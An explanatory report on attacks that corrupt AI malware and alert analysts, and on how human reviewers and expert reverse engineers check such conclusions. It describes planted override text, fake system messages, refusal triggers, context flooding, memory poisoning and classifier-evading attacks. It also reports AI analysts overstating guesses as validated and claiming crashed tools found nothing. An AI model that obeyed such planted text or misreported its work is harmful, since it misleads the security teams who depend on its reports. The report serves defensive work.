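# Human oversight of AI security analysts whose conclusions attackers may have corrupted

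## What AI security analysts do and what a human reviewer decides

An AI security analyst is a language model that examines programs, security alerts or source code and reports its conclusions. It can usually operate other software as well. Security teams use these systems because suspicious material arrives faster than people can read it. A human reviewer decides what to do with each conclusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert handling, finds that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions to AI alone.

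People who write malicious software (malware) have long tried to frustrate those who analyse it, and some now include text aimed at AI analysts. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes malware files that contain sentences addressed to a language model, including a claim that there is no need to analyse the file. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that an attacker places in analysed material so that a model will treat it as an instruction. Prompt injection or subtler manipulation can produce a corrupted conclusion, meaning a wrong or missing conclusion that an attacker caused by shaping what the AI analyst reads.

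### From a suspicious file to a written report

Suppose a company's mail filter holds back an attachment, a Windows program that none of the company's scanners recognises. Somebody has to work out whether the program is malicious and, if it is, what it can do. They have only the binary, the compiled form that the machine runs, which lacks the source code's comments and most of its meaningful names. Working out what a program does without its source code or documentation is called reverse engineering.

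The easiest things to extract from the file are its strings, which are runs of readable characters such as web addresses, file names and error messages. The strings in this attachment include a web address and an instruction to skip network checks because the program is a "benign config parser", meaning a harmless reader of settings files. (The instruction is an example from *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of how binaries mislead AI analysts.) Finding a string proves that the text is in the file, but the program may never use it.

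The next step is to read the code. A disassembler translates the machine's instructions one at a time into a readable notation. The result is faithful but very long, and it has no variables or types. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something that looks like source code, but it introduces errors. Reviewers and AI analysts mostly read this decompiled version. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of language models in reverse engineering, call decompiled code notoriously imprecise because it gets types wrong, makes the order of execution hard to follow and gives variables names like var1 and var2.

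The methods described so far are static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Dynamic analysis observes the program while it runs, normally in a sandbox, a contained system that executes the file and records its actions. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* that programs can load further code after they start, so some behaviour appears only when the program runs. However, a run that shows nothing malicious is weak evidence that a program is safe, because malware may delay its malicious actions or withhold them if it detects a sandbox. Human analysts use both methods. Most of the 21 professionals interviewed by Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* started with a sandbox run or light static analysis, and some went on to detailed static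 analysis if the sample required it.

These methods provide evidence of very different strength. In the practitioner's guide *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) tells reviewers to ask of every conclusion whether the evidence is a string, code capable of the behaviour, or the sample observed doing it. These form an evidence ladder, from weakest to strongest. For the claim that the attachment contacts a server, the weakest evidence is the web address among the strings. A function that the program can reach and that opens a connection to that address is stronger, and a sandbox record of the connection is stronger still.

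An AI analyst works through the same material using tools. The model writes a request, say for the decompiled text of one function. A program carries out the request and returns text, which the model reads before writing its next request. In the experiment reported in *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), each model had 61 static analysis tools and finished by submitting a write-up, and the best models matched top human analysts on two small programs. Whatever the tools return goes into the same stream of text as the reviewer's question, so the note about the harmless parser reaches the model in much the same form as a genuine instruction.

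Project Ire, a malware classifier that Microsoft introduced in August 2025, is a well-documented example of the whole process. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. The system then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can lead to which others, and the model goes through the important functions one by one. The system records each result in a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. A separate validator checks the claims in the draft report against that log, and the system issues a final report that classifies the file as malicious or benign.

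One of Microsoft's published sample reports covers a program that disables antivirus software. The system found a function that shuts down running processes whose names match security products, and it correctly classified the file as malicious. It also suggested that a second function might be there to obstruct debugging. The validator found no support for that suggestion, and the report includes that caveat. The suggestion was wrong, and Microsoft's engineers fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules.

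A claim is a single checkable statement, such as "this file contacts no server", and a report with the right verdict can still contain a wrong one. Such errors matter because people act on individual claims as well as the verdict. For example, a security team that blocks the servers named in a report is relying on those claims being correct.

### What the reviewer can do, and what a mistake costs

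The reviewer can accept a conclusion, reject it, check further or escalate. Accepting it means acting on it, by releasing the attachment or blocking it on every machine the company owns. Rejecting it means declining to act on it, but a reviewer who rejects "harmless" has not yet shown that the file is malicious. Checking further means reading the code or running the file, and escalating means passing the case to someone with more time, access or skill. Both only postpone the choice, and they use up staff time, which is scarce. In Zeltser's division of labour, the human verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions, even where the AI agent plans the work, runs the tools and interprets the output.

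Once the reviewer does accept or reject, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The conclusion is right | The conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | The team takes the right action at little cost in human time | The team acts on an error: it lets malware run, or blocks harmless software |
| Reviewer rejects | The team loses a correct finding and may put an error in its place | The reviewer stops the error but still has to find the right answer |

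*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, calls inappropriate reliance on a machine "misuse" and rejection of what the machine can do "disuse". The damage also depends on whether the AI analyst called the item malicious or harmless. Distrusting the analyst by default is not safe, because a reviewer who overrules a correct "malicious" verdict on an attachment lets it run, just as if they had accepted a false clean verdict (a conclusion that a file, alert or piece of code is harmless).

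The harm an error does also depends on the job. In malware triage, the first sorting of incoming files, wrongly clearing a malicious file can let a working attack onto somebody's computer, and a false alarm may disable legitimate software wherever the block applies. In vulnerability finding, the AI analyst searches code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. A false finding wastes a developer's hours, though the developer can often expose it by trying to trigger the supposed flaw. A missed flaw stays in the product, and nothing draws attention to it.

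Alert handling is the highest-volume task. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems, process tens of thousands of automated alerts a day, very few of which correspond to confirmed break-ins. First-line triage either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper analysis. Escalating a harmless alert takes attention from the others, while a real alert that is closed may never be looked at again.

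In all three jobs, a clean verdict ends the inquiry, so it should require the most evidence. AI analysts do not necessarily gather more evidence before reaching one. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common designs and found that they ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it. Four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert.

In Microsoft's early tests of Project Ire, the system's "malicious" verdicts were much more reliable than its "harmless" ones. The company ran it on nearly 4,000 difficult files that its other automated tools could not classify. Of the files the system called malicious, 89% were, but it caught only 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. Together, these figures imply that somewhat more than half of all the files were malware, as were roughly half of those the system called harmless. A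 reviewer could therefore have accepted a "malicious" verdict on this collection with fair confidence, but a "harmless" verdict was about as likely to be wrong as right. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. The system was a prototype tested on unusually hard material, and the proportions would be much better on ordinary files.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. A well-calibrated reviewer of those 4,000 files would have trusted the system a lot on one verdict and hardly at all on the other.

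*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated recommendations. A reviewer with this bias tends to follow a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence independently, and may agree with a report after reading nothing else. Most of the time the report is right and no harm follows, but if it wrongly concludes that something is safe, the reviewer may never find out.

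### Ordinary errors and errors that an attacker chose

Computer security has an old argument against treating a corrupted conclusion as an ordinary mistake, to be handled with the usual allowance for error. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compares a network under an opponent's control to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) explains that reliable software only has to survive random faults and honest mistakes, whereas secure software has to survive an attacker who looks for the worst fault and will trigger it repeatedly.

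AI analysts make plenty of ordinary errors. Zeltser warns that agents can report that a tool found nothing when it had crashed or timed out, and can mistake a tool's own help text for traces of malware. In the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues, the AI analysts often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert. In investigations where the searches came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. Such errors are more common where logs are sparse or code is hard to read, but they don't depend on what any particular attacker needs, so the system's past record is a reasonable guide to its next answer.

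An attacker can get many malicious files past an AI analyst while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose an analyst that errs on 1% of files of every kind reviews 10,000 files, 20 of them malicious files from one attacker. It will miss an average of 0.2 of those 20, so most such batches will contain no miss. If the attacker adds text that changes the verdict 35% of the time, about the success rate of the best techniques in the test runs that Fetterman reports, an average of seven of the 20 will get through. Overall accuracy will fall from 99% to about 98.9%, which nobody monitoring that number would notice.

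Running the analysis again helps less against planted text than against ordinary error. If a model misreads a function by chance, it may well read it correctly on a second run, and the disagreement alerts the reviewer. Planted text is still in the file on the second run and can mislead the model again. An attacker with access to similar models can also test the text beforehand and keep the version that works.

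The attacker can also fake corroboration. In the example, the note about the harmless parser appears among the strings, as a constant in the decompiled code, and in a tool's summary of the function containing that constant. An AI analyst that treats these as separate findings can present three pieces of evidence for a clean verdict, though all three are copies of one sentence the attacker wrote. Santos-Grueiro tested false corroboration with two models and 16 purpose-built programs, combining the output of three analysis tools. A check that counted each supporting record separately approved the false claim in all 32 cases, while one that first grouped records by origin approved it in none and still accepted all 32 well-supported claims used for comparison. Because the programs were synthetic, the result shows that false corroboration can work this way, but not how common it is in real malware.

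Reviewers naturally look for missing citations and unsupported claims, which often reveal ordinary errors, as with the debugging claim in Microsoft's example. This check is less reliable for a corrupted conclusion, which may have more citations than an uncorrupted one.

In the situation Santos-Grueiro models, the attacker controls the file, and through it much of what the tools display, but not the tools themselves or the human's instructions. A reviewer can therefore ask where each piece of evidence came from and who controlled its content. The answer can differ within a single record. If a sandbox logs that the attachment opened a connection and sent a message, the entry is good evidence that the connection happened, because the sandbox itself generated it, but the attacker still controlled the wording of the message.

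## How attackers corrupt an AI analyst's conclusions

An attacker who controls a file has several ways to corrupt an AI analyst's conclusion, and asking for a clean verdict is only the most direct. Reviewers rarely see the planted text, because they read the report and not the thousands of lines behind it. It is therefore useful to sort the attacks by what the reviewer sees:

- A false clean verdict: the report calls a malicious file harmless, which usually ends the inquiry.
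- A refusal or aborted analysis: the model declines to continue, or stops partway because fake error messages indicate that its tools have failed.
- False corroboration: the report supports a wrong claim with several pieces of evidence that all go back to one thing the attacker wrote.
- A false statement carried over from earlier notes: AI analysts can save notes between sessions, and a guess that the attacker prompted in one session can reappear later as an established fact.
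- Invented findings: the report lists problems that do not exist, and staff spend hours ruling them out.

A refusal can still help an attacker, although it looks like the least dangerous of these because the failure seems obvious. Whether anyone notices it depends on the surrounding software. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), a security company's history of a long series of attacks on shared code, points out that a malicious package will pass any scanning system that treats "refused to analyse" as equivalent to "clean". Even if the system alerts a human, the human takes time to respond, and Bianco (2026) argues in *Sorry, I can’t help with that* that this delay may give the attacker enough time to finish.

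### Attacks found in real malware

The earliest family in Fetterman's survey of malware aimed at AI analysts is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, which has no effect when the script runs, describes the script as harmless arithmetic that nobody needs to analyse. Over the following 15 months Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. The copying shows that the trick takes little effort and that some attackers expect AI analysts to read their files. It is poor evidence that the trick works, because attackers can rarely see what a defender's AI analyst concluded.

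The first public report of such an attempt came from the security company Check Point in June 2025. Its paper *In the Wild* describes a Windows program that an anonymous user had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many scanners. The program looked like a half-finished experiment. It contained text telling any model that read it to drop its previous instructions, take on a different role and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and carried on with the analysis. However, the text was crude, and Check Point expected later attempts to be better.

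A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac program that steals data and gives its operator remote access, and attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fabricated system messages. They imitate the markers that analysis software puts around material from a file, which makes the attacker's text harder to tell apart from the system's own. Some report expired credentials, exhausted memory or a full disk, and others warn of security flaws that do not exist. SentinelLABS concludes that the attackers wanted the model to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. If a model passed on the false warnings, the reviewer would also have to deal with made-up findings.

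SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the text and reports no test of whether the messages misled any model. None of the static scanning engines on VirusTotal detected the file at the time, but that is not evidence that the messages worked, because they target language models and a conventional scanner can miss a new file for many other reasons.

In June 2026 attackers also planted malicious code in packages on the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers download shared code. Researchers named this campaign Hades. Zscaler counts 37 malicious files across 19 packages. The malware stole passwords and access keys. The attackers had placed a block of readable text before the scrambled code, and according to StepSecurity (2026) it contained instructions for any model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report. ESET's *GuardBreaker*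 (2026) reports that another company, Socket, found fake system instructions together with material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. Both accounts may be right, because an attacker might want a clean verdict from some models and a refusal from others.

Zscaler lists the false clean verdict as "observed" in the Hades files, but the evidence it gives is the planted text, not a scanner result that the text changed. StepSecurity argues that scanners could be misled if they pass raw text to a model, but it also reports no case of this happening.

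The attack that ESET named GuardBreaker aimed only to make an AI scanner refuse its task. In the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine, the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a script designed to install further malware. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. Models are trained to decline such requests, and the group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would decline this one and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it does not report that a scanner refused.

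ESET also describes a software package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. The attacker probably wanted to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that the script would fall outside it. This attack doesn't rely on giving the model instructions or triggering a safety rule. If the analyst's software cuts off long files without reporting it, the reviewer may receive a clean verdict based only on the harmless part of the file.

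Defenders largely agree that refusals are dangerous, but they emphasise different remedies. Bianco wants security teams to control the safety limits on their own AI analysts, and to be able to lift particular limits when authorised, instead of relying on limits fixed by the model's provider. Zscaler recommends that teams always escalate a file when the AI refuses to analyse it, instead of clearing it. This rule is simpler and works whoever sets the limits. Under it, the text in GuardBreaker would draw attention to the script. The rule does take staff time, because ordinary security work can also produce refusals and an attacker could send many files designed to cause them.

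### Malicious skills for AI agents

Attackers have also turned to skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that people download to extend what an AI agent can do. In early 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that within a few days the company had detected hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. By October the company had analysed 35,878 skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew attention to skills whose instructions are hidden from human reviewers.

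Skills are harder to screen for planted instructions than programs are. A sentence addressed to a language model is out of place in a compiled program and therefore suspicious, but a skill consists almost entirely of such sentences, so a scanner has to distinguish the harmful instructions from the ordinary ones.

The evidence of false clean verdicts is better here than in the malware cases, although planted text may have played no part in them. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers an investigation by the company AIR Security into fake copies of popular skills for coding agents. The copies carried a genuine, validly signed program alongside a malicious component. On 26 November 2026, AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still held the malicious files. One of the skills was still available in a marketplace, where it was listed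 as having passed three independent security audits. It apparently passed because the attackers had hidden the harmful part behind a legitimate one.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which AIR built a fake skill and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. This is weaker evidence because the skill was harmless, so the scanners were not strictly wrong to pass it. The demonstration does show how far an unknown publisher's skill can spread once it has passed.

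In all these cases, researchers have documented what attackers attempted much better than what they achieved. Fetterman's survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. This is a tiny number by malware standards, though this kind of search counts only text it can detect. The survey's estimate that the best techniques succeed in about 35% of runs comes from tests rather than observed attacks. Researchers have had to build their own examples to find out how, and how often, planted material misleads a model.

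### Treating file content as an instruction, as proof or as an earlier result

Santos-Grueiro observes that an AI analyst can reach a wrong conclusion even when its analysis tools work perfectly. After a tool correctly extracts text from the file, the analyst may wrongly treat that text as an instruction, as proof of a claim, or as a previously established result.

Santos-Grueiro calls treating file content as an instruction "authority confusion." In the earlier example of the held attachment with a note about skipping network checks, the analyst can safely quote the note, call it suspicious, or take it as a reason to examine the network code more closely. Authority confusion occurs if the analyst drops the network checks because of the note, as though the reviewer had written it. This can lead to a false clean verdict or an aborted analysis.

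Evidence confusion, in which the analyst treats file content as proof, does not require an instruction. False corroboration is one form of it, and can make a harmless program look malicious or a malicious one look harmless. Suppose a program contains a label that names password theft but has no reachable code that steals passwords. An AI analyst that counts each tool's copy of the label as separate evidence may report several false findings of password theft.

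Genuine records can mislead in a similar way. Some package libraries publish a signed record of which system built each package, so that users can detect a substitute. In May 2026, according to Zscaler, attackers ran malicious code inside a legitimate project's build system and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The signed records were valid because the trusted system had built the packages. An AI analyst that cited such a record as evidence that a package was harmless would be citing accurate information that does not support its conclusion.

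The remaining failure, which Santos-Grueiro calls tainted-state promotion, involves the analyst's memory. An AI analyst might note in one session that a file may belong to a certain malware family. If it retrieves the note in a later session and reports the family as confirmed without new evidence, it is treating a guess as fact only because the guess was stored. A reviewer who sees only the later report can't tell that the statement began as a guess, or that it came from text the attacker controlled.

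Malicious skills already exploit the memory of general-purpose agents. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent will do the next time it starts. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted in an agent's memory file can remain after the user deletes the skill that put them there. Neither source discusses AI security analysts, but an analyst that keeps notes between cases has the same weakness, because its notes about a malicious file remain after the file is removed.

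There is little experimental evidence on carried-over statements. In Santos-Grueiro's test of stored notes, with eight programs and two models, the models tried to save an unproven claim as validated in eight of 16 cases. A separate check on the evidence downgraded all eight before the system stored them. The test shows that a model may overstate a guess when it first records it. When the models later read the notes back without new evidence, neither tried to upgrade a claim, so the test does not show whether the control on later upgrades would work.

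### How often planted text led to unsafe actions

Santos-Grueiro's clearest results concern file content that the AI analyst treats as an instruction. The main experiment used 20 purpose-built programs, each in a clean and an attacked version. Both versions passed the same checks on their behaviour, but the attacked one contained material intended to make the AI analyst request a particular unsafe action. Two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, analysed both versions of every program, which gave 40 clean cases and 40 attacked ones.

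When the system simply mixed the file's text into the models' input, the models requested the unsafe action in 35 of the 40 attacked cases. They never requested it in the 40 clean cases, so the planted material was responsible. The programs were harmless and the experiment only recorded requests, so no damage followed.

Two protections were then added, one after the other. The first marked everything from the file as data and kept it apart from the human's instructions, which reduced the number of unsafe requests from 35 to 15. The model still made an unsafe request in more than a third of attacked cases, so it cannot be relied on to prevent them without outside checks. According to ESET, this is because current language models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The marking is part of the text the model reads, and the model may fail to respect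 it.

The second protection did not depend on the model. To run a tool in this design, the model has to submit a structured request that names the tool, the settings, the purpose and the records that prompted the request. An ordinary program with fixed rules then compares the request with what the human has permitted. It refuses, for example, requests for unrestricted command-line access or for connections to a destination the attacker chose. The program does not interpret the text in the file, so that text cannot change how the program applies its rules.

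| Condition | Result in 40 cases |
|---|---|
| Clean programs, no protection | 0 unsafe requests |
| Attacked programs, no protection | 35 unsafe requests |
| Attacked programs, file content marked as data | 15 unsafe requests |
| Same 15 requests, with a permission check outside the model | 0 allowed |
| Matching requests that came from the human analyst | 40 allowed |

The last row matters because a check that refused everything would also have stopped all 15 unsafe requests, whereas this one still let the human's requests through. Even with those requests allowed, only eight of the 40 cases with a human request met the study's standard for a successful task.

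A permission check prevents harmful actions but not wrong conclusions. If planted text leads an AI analyst to skip the network checks on an attachment, the analyst makes no request for the permission check to refuse. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that material from the file may still influence which permitted checks the model chooses. A team with a strict permission check can therefore be fairly confident that a malicious file will not take over the analyst's tools, but the check gives the team no more reason to believe a clean verdict.

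Prompt injection succeeded less often in two other tests in the same study, so 35 in 40 is not a general success rate. An earlier, broader test covered 30 programs and four models, and counted several kinds of failure. Without protections, the models accepted the planted claim or instruction in 38 of 480 attacked cases, or about 8%. A later test used 16 further programs and real analysis tools. The planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but they made no unsafe requests, so the test did not show the permission check stopping an attack.

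These tests used different programs, prompts and measures, so they can't show which difference mattered. Together with Check Point's two failures and Fetterman's 35%, they show that the success rate varies greatly with the model, the planted material and the way the system presents the file. A security team therefore can't rely on a rate from someone else's experiment. It would have to test its own system, and test again whenever it changed the model or the tools.

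### Why filters miss some planted text

One defense is to search each file for planted instructions before the model reads it. Fetterman is optimistic about this defense, reasoning that a language model can only respond to text it can read, so the attacker has to leave the text readable and defenders can always detect it. Fetterman's survey relies on such searches.

Text that a defender could detect may still get past a particular filter. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tested two filters on 20 small programs. Each program contained an attack meant to make an AI analyst describe a different program instead of the one it was given. Without a filter, the attack succeeded in all 20 cases against Qwen3-8B, the model it was designed for, and in 65% of cases against a larger model, OSS-120B.

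The simpler filter looked for the fixed text format used in the original attacks. When the researchers changed the format slightly, the filter caught none of the 20 programs. The change made the attacks less effective, but they still succeeded in eight cases against the smaller model and ten against the larger one. The filter needs an exact match, whereas a language model can recognise many variations of the format. Adding more patterns to the filter does not solve the problem, because an attacker can keep inventing new variations.

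The other filter was a classifier, a small neural network trained on examples to recognise planted text. It did much better, catching all 20 programs in both the original and the altered format when it read the list of strings from each file. It did less well on decompiled code, where it flagged 15 of the 24 functions that contained an attack, because the same words are harder to spot when program code surrounds them.

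Tools that list a file's strings and tools that decompile its code do not always show the same text, so a filter that reads only the strings can approve a file whose planted text reaches the model through the decompiler. To avoid this gap, the filter has to check all the text the model will read, in the form the model will read it.

Crawford and McClure then tested adaptive attacks, using an automated search for planted text that would both mislead the AI analyst and get past the classifier. The search succeeded for all 20 programs when the classifier read only the strings, and for 13 when it read the decompiled code. This was a demanding test because the search could use the classifier's own scores. A real attacker might not have that access, and would then have to work by trial and error or practise on a similar classifier. The programs were also simple and the main model was small, so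 the results are a weak guide to how a current commercial system would perform.

Filters also raise false alarms. In a small test set, roughly an eighth of the material contained attacks, and about one in six of the items the classifier flagged were harmless. Far fewer files in a real stream contain attacks, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

A filter that looks for instructions cannot catch every attack in this section. A misleading label offered as proof contains no instruction, and neither does a phrase repeated until the context window is full. A genuine signature looks the same on a malicious package as on a harmless one. Filters are most useful against the crude, copied text that Fetterman found in real malware. A match on such text is itself informative, because ordinary programs have little reason to include messages urging an AI analyst to stop. The reviewer should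 receive any match with the text that triggered it. If the filter finds nothing, a clean verdict still needs as much evidence as before.

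## How expert reverse engineers form and test hypotheses

Since filters miss some planted text, a reviewer may have to test an AI analyst's conclusion against the program itself. Expert reverse engineers routinely test their own conclusions this way. They usually guess what some part of the program does, find a way to check the guess, and use the answer to decide where to look next, rather than reading the program from beginning to end.

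Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) studied this process in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*. They asked 16 people with at least three years' experience to choose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeat the work on a shared screen, while an interviewer asked about their decisions. Eleven participants looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both, but all worked in much the same way. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, whereas the original work had taken several hours to weeks. The participants already knew how the analysis ended, so their demonstrations were probably tidier than the original work.

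### From an overview to a specific question

The experts usually began with an overview of the program, which helped them decide which parts to examine. Fifteen of the 16 listed its strings and the operating-system functions it calls, and seven ran it to see what it did in ordinary use. One participant ran a program and saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, then searched the code for the pop-up's text, hoping to find the licence check nearby.

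Next they scanned the chosen parts for beacons, which are patterns that suggest what a piece of code does, so that the analyst doesn't have to read it line by line. A beacon can be a string, a call to a system function, a constant or the shape of a loop. In one malware sample, a participant noticed the addresses of three well-known websites, followed by code that tried to connect to each and reported whether it had succeeded. The participant had seen this pattern in other programs and inferred that the malware was checking whether the computer was online.

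Most hypotheses start with a resemblance to something the expert has seen before. When nothing looks familiar, the expert has to work from the program's behaviour or a closer reading of the code, which takes longer. Experts also learn from experience what to skip. One participant avoided any function the program used in a hundred places, because it was probably an error check the compiler had added.

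Beacons are a weak point if the program's author wants to mislead, because strings take almost no effort to plant. The note in the held attachment that describes it as a harmless parser is in effect a false beacon. Votipka and colleagues did not study planted beacons. Their participants usually treated a beacon as a reason to investigate, which gave them some protection, but they sometimes stopped there. One was reading a function in a card game line by line, noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, and recognised a deck of cards. A second clue pointed to poker, and the participant moved on. This saved time and did no harm in a practice program, but an attacker could plant similar constants to make an analyst stop reading.

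### Testing a guess and deciding when to run the program

Once the experts had a specific question, they set up small experiments to answer it. Thirteen of the 16 ran the program under conditions they chose. One suspected that a program would reach potentially vulnerable code only if it received two files with a particular first line. To test this, the participant supplied two such files and used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its memory, to see whether the program reached that code and what happened there.

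Some experts compared the program with a known reference. One participant thought a malware sample was using Blowfish, a published encryption method, so they downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros. Matching output would support the guess, and different output would suggest that the malware's author had changed the method. The attacker had no control over the reference because it came from outside the file.

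Experts can also test a guess by reading the code. One participant wondered whether a program could be made to use a piece of memory before anything had been written there, and traced all four routes through the relevant function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned an error code that made the program exit. The participant concluded that the flaw could not occur, which required checking all four routes. A verdict that a program is clean often depends on claims that something never happens, and a single unexamined route can make such a claim false.

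The experts mostly read code in the early stages and ran it in the later ones. They switched to running it when the logic became too tangled to follow by reading and a run could answer the question directly. They kept reading when the question concerned only a few simple lines, and the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines one by one. They also kept reading when the program was hard to run. One participant, who was analysing software from a cheap camera, would have had to emulate the camera's hardware first. Another found switching tools daunting and stayed with the familiar ones. A reviewer should therefore not assume that an analyst who only read the code thought a run unnecessary, since the analyst may have found it too difficult to run.

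Experts sometimes alter malware before running it to stop it from hiding its behaviour. One participant studying malware that checked for a debugger changed the check so that it always returned "no". A run after such a change is better evidence of what the malware does than an ordinary run in which nothing happened, though the malware may contain other checks that the analyst hasn't found.

### Inferring the best explanation

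*A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security* (Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, 2022) describes the way reverse engineers form and test hypotheses as abductive reasoning. The analyst starts from an observation, infers the explanation that best accounts for it, and then looks for evidence for and against that explanation.

The web address in the held attachment is a simple example. The program might fetch an attacker's commands from that address, check it for software updates, or never use it at all. Finding the address again in the decompiled code doesn't help an analyst choose between these explanations, because it fits all three. A function that downloads text from the address and runs it as a command is more useful evidence, because it fits the first explanation much better than the others.

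For *Eliciting a Sensemaking Process from Verbal Protocols of Reverse Engineers*, Bryant, Mills and colleagues (2012) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out how a small practice program checked serial numbers. The participants set a goal, planned how to reach it, acted, noticed something, interpreted it, added it to what they knew and formed a new hypothesis. The hypothesis was usually a statement they could verify, such as that a certain system function gave the program access to part of a window, and verifying it became their next goal.

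Participants who did not reach a hypothesis had nothing specific to look for, so they got stuck and went back to browsing the code. This is a plausible account of how people get lost in a large program, but the researchers analysed the recordings of only two people. *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations* (Bryant, 2012) develops the same account into a broader theory, using a case study and interviews with experts. In this theory, reverse engineering is sensemaking, the gradual building of a mental model from scattered and ambiguous information.

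Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed 12 analysts from one company, who had up to two hours to decide whether someone could get past the checks in a program that unlocked a device. The analysts could read the program but not run it. Anyone who started the program with more than five arguments (pieces of text typed after its name) could unlock the device without a valid password. Four of the 12 analysts found this flaw.

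The researchers sorted what the participants said and did into types of activity. They counted 263 instances of forming a hypothesis but only 145 of testing or assessing one. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that analysts guess more than they check. People may find it easier to voice a guess than to describe a check, and the rules barred participants from running the program, which 11 of the 12 said they would have done to answer some of their questions.

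This study also casts doubt on the sequence of overview, scanning and experiment. The participants switched constantly between activities and often went back to earlier ones, and it was hard to tell from their activity how close they were to an answer. The two accounts partly agree, because Votipka and colleagues also describe a loop between scanning and experiment. Their phases describe fairly well how an analysis progresses over hours or days, but are of little use for predicting what an expert will do in the next five minutes.

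The task instructions listed functions that participants could ignore, but several participants checked for themselves whether those functions mattered, even though they had no particular reason to suspect the instructions. This small finding is especially relevant to reviewers because an AI analyst's report also indicates, directly or by omission, which parts of a program do not matter.

### What experts read, skip and revisit

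*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured how people read code instead of asking them about it. The researchers recorded 72 people (39 novices and 33 experts) for a total of about 272 hours as they solved two puzzles, each of which required finding the input that would make a program print a success message. Participants worked in a web page that blurred all but one basic block (a run of instructions with no branches in the middle) at a time. This let the researchers record which blocks each person looked at and for how long.

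| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never opened, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Total visits to blocks (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |

The experts saved time partly by reading less. Only 61% of the blocks mattered to the solution, and experts could often rule out a whole branch after looking at its first few blocks. The five fastest experts on the harder puzzle opened between 60% and 80% of its blocks, while the five slowest opened between 80% and 100%. Novices were more likely to skim most of the program first and then return to the same code repeatedly.

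The experts often returned to code they had already seen. They made 1,368 visits to a total of 155 blocks, and nearly nine in ten were return visits. For most blocks, their longest visit came after the first.

A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers defined expertise partly by speed. They counted as experts everyone who finished both puzzles within 172 minutes, the slowest time among people who said they reverse engineered programs often. This guaranteed that the "experts" would be faster, and a slow but meticulous analyst would have counted as a novice. Some experts started at the beginning of the program and others worked backwards from the success message, but the researchers found no significant link between these choices and the time taken.

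Skipping code is also riskier in malware than in the study's puzzles, where the code that looked irrelevant was irrelevant. An attacker who knows what experts tend to skip could hide malicious code there, for example by disguising an important function as an error handler. The study did not test this, but it is a reason for reviewers to be wary of copying the experts' speed. A reviewer who skips part of a program should be able to justify doing so without relying on the attacker's labels.

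### Which evidence people and machines use to classify malware

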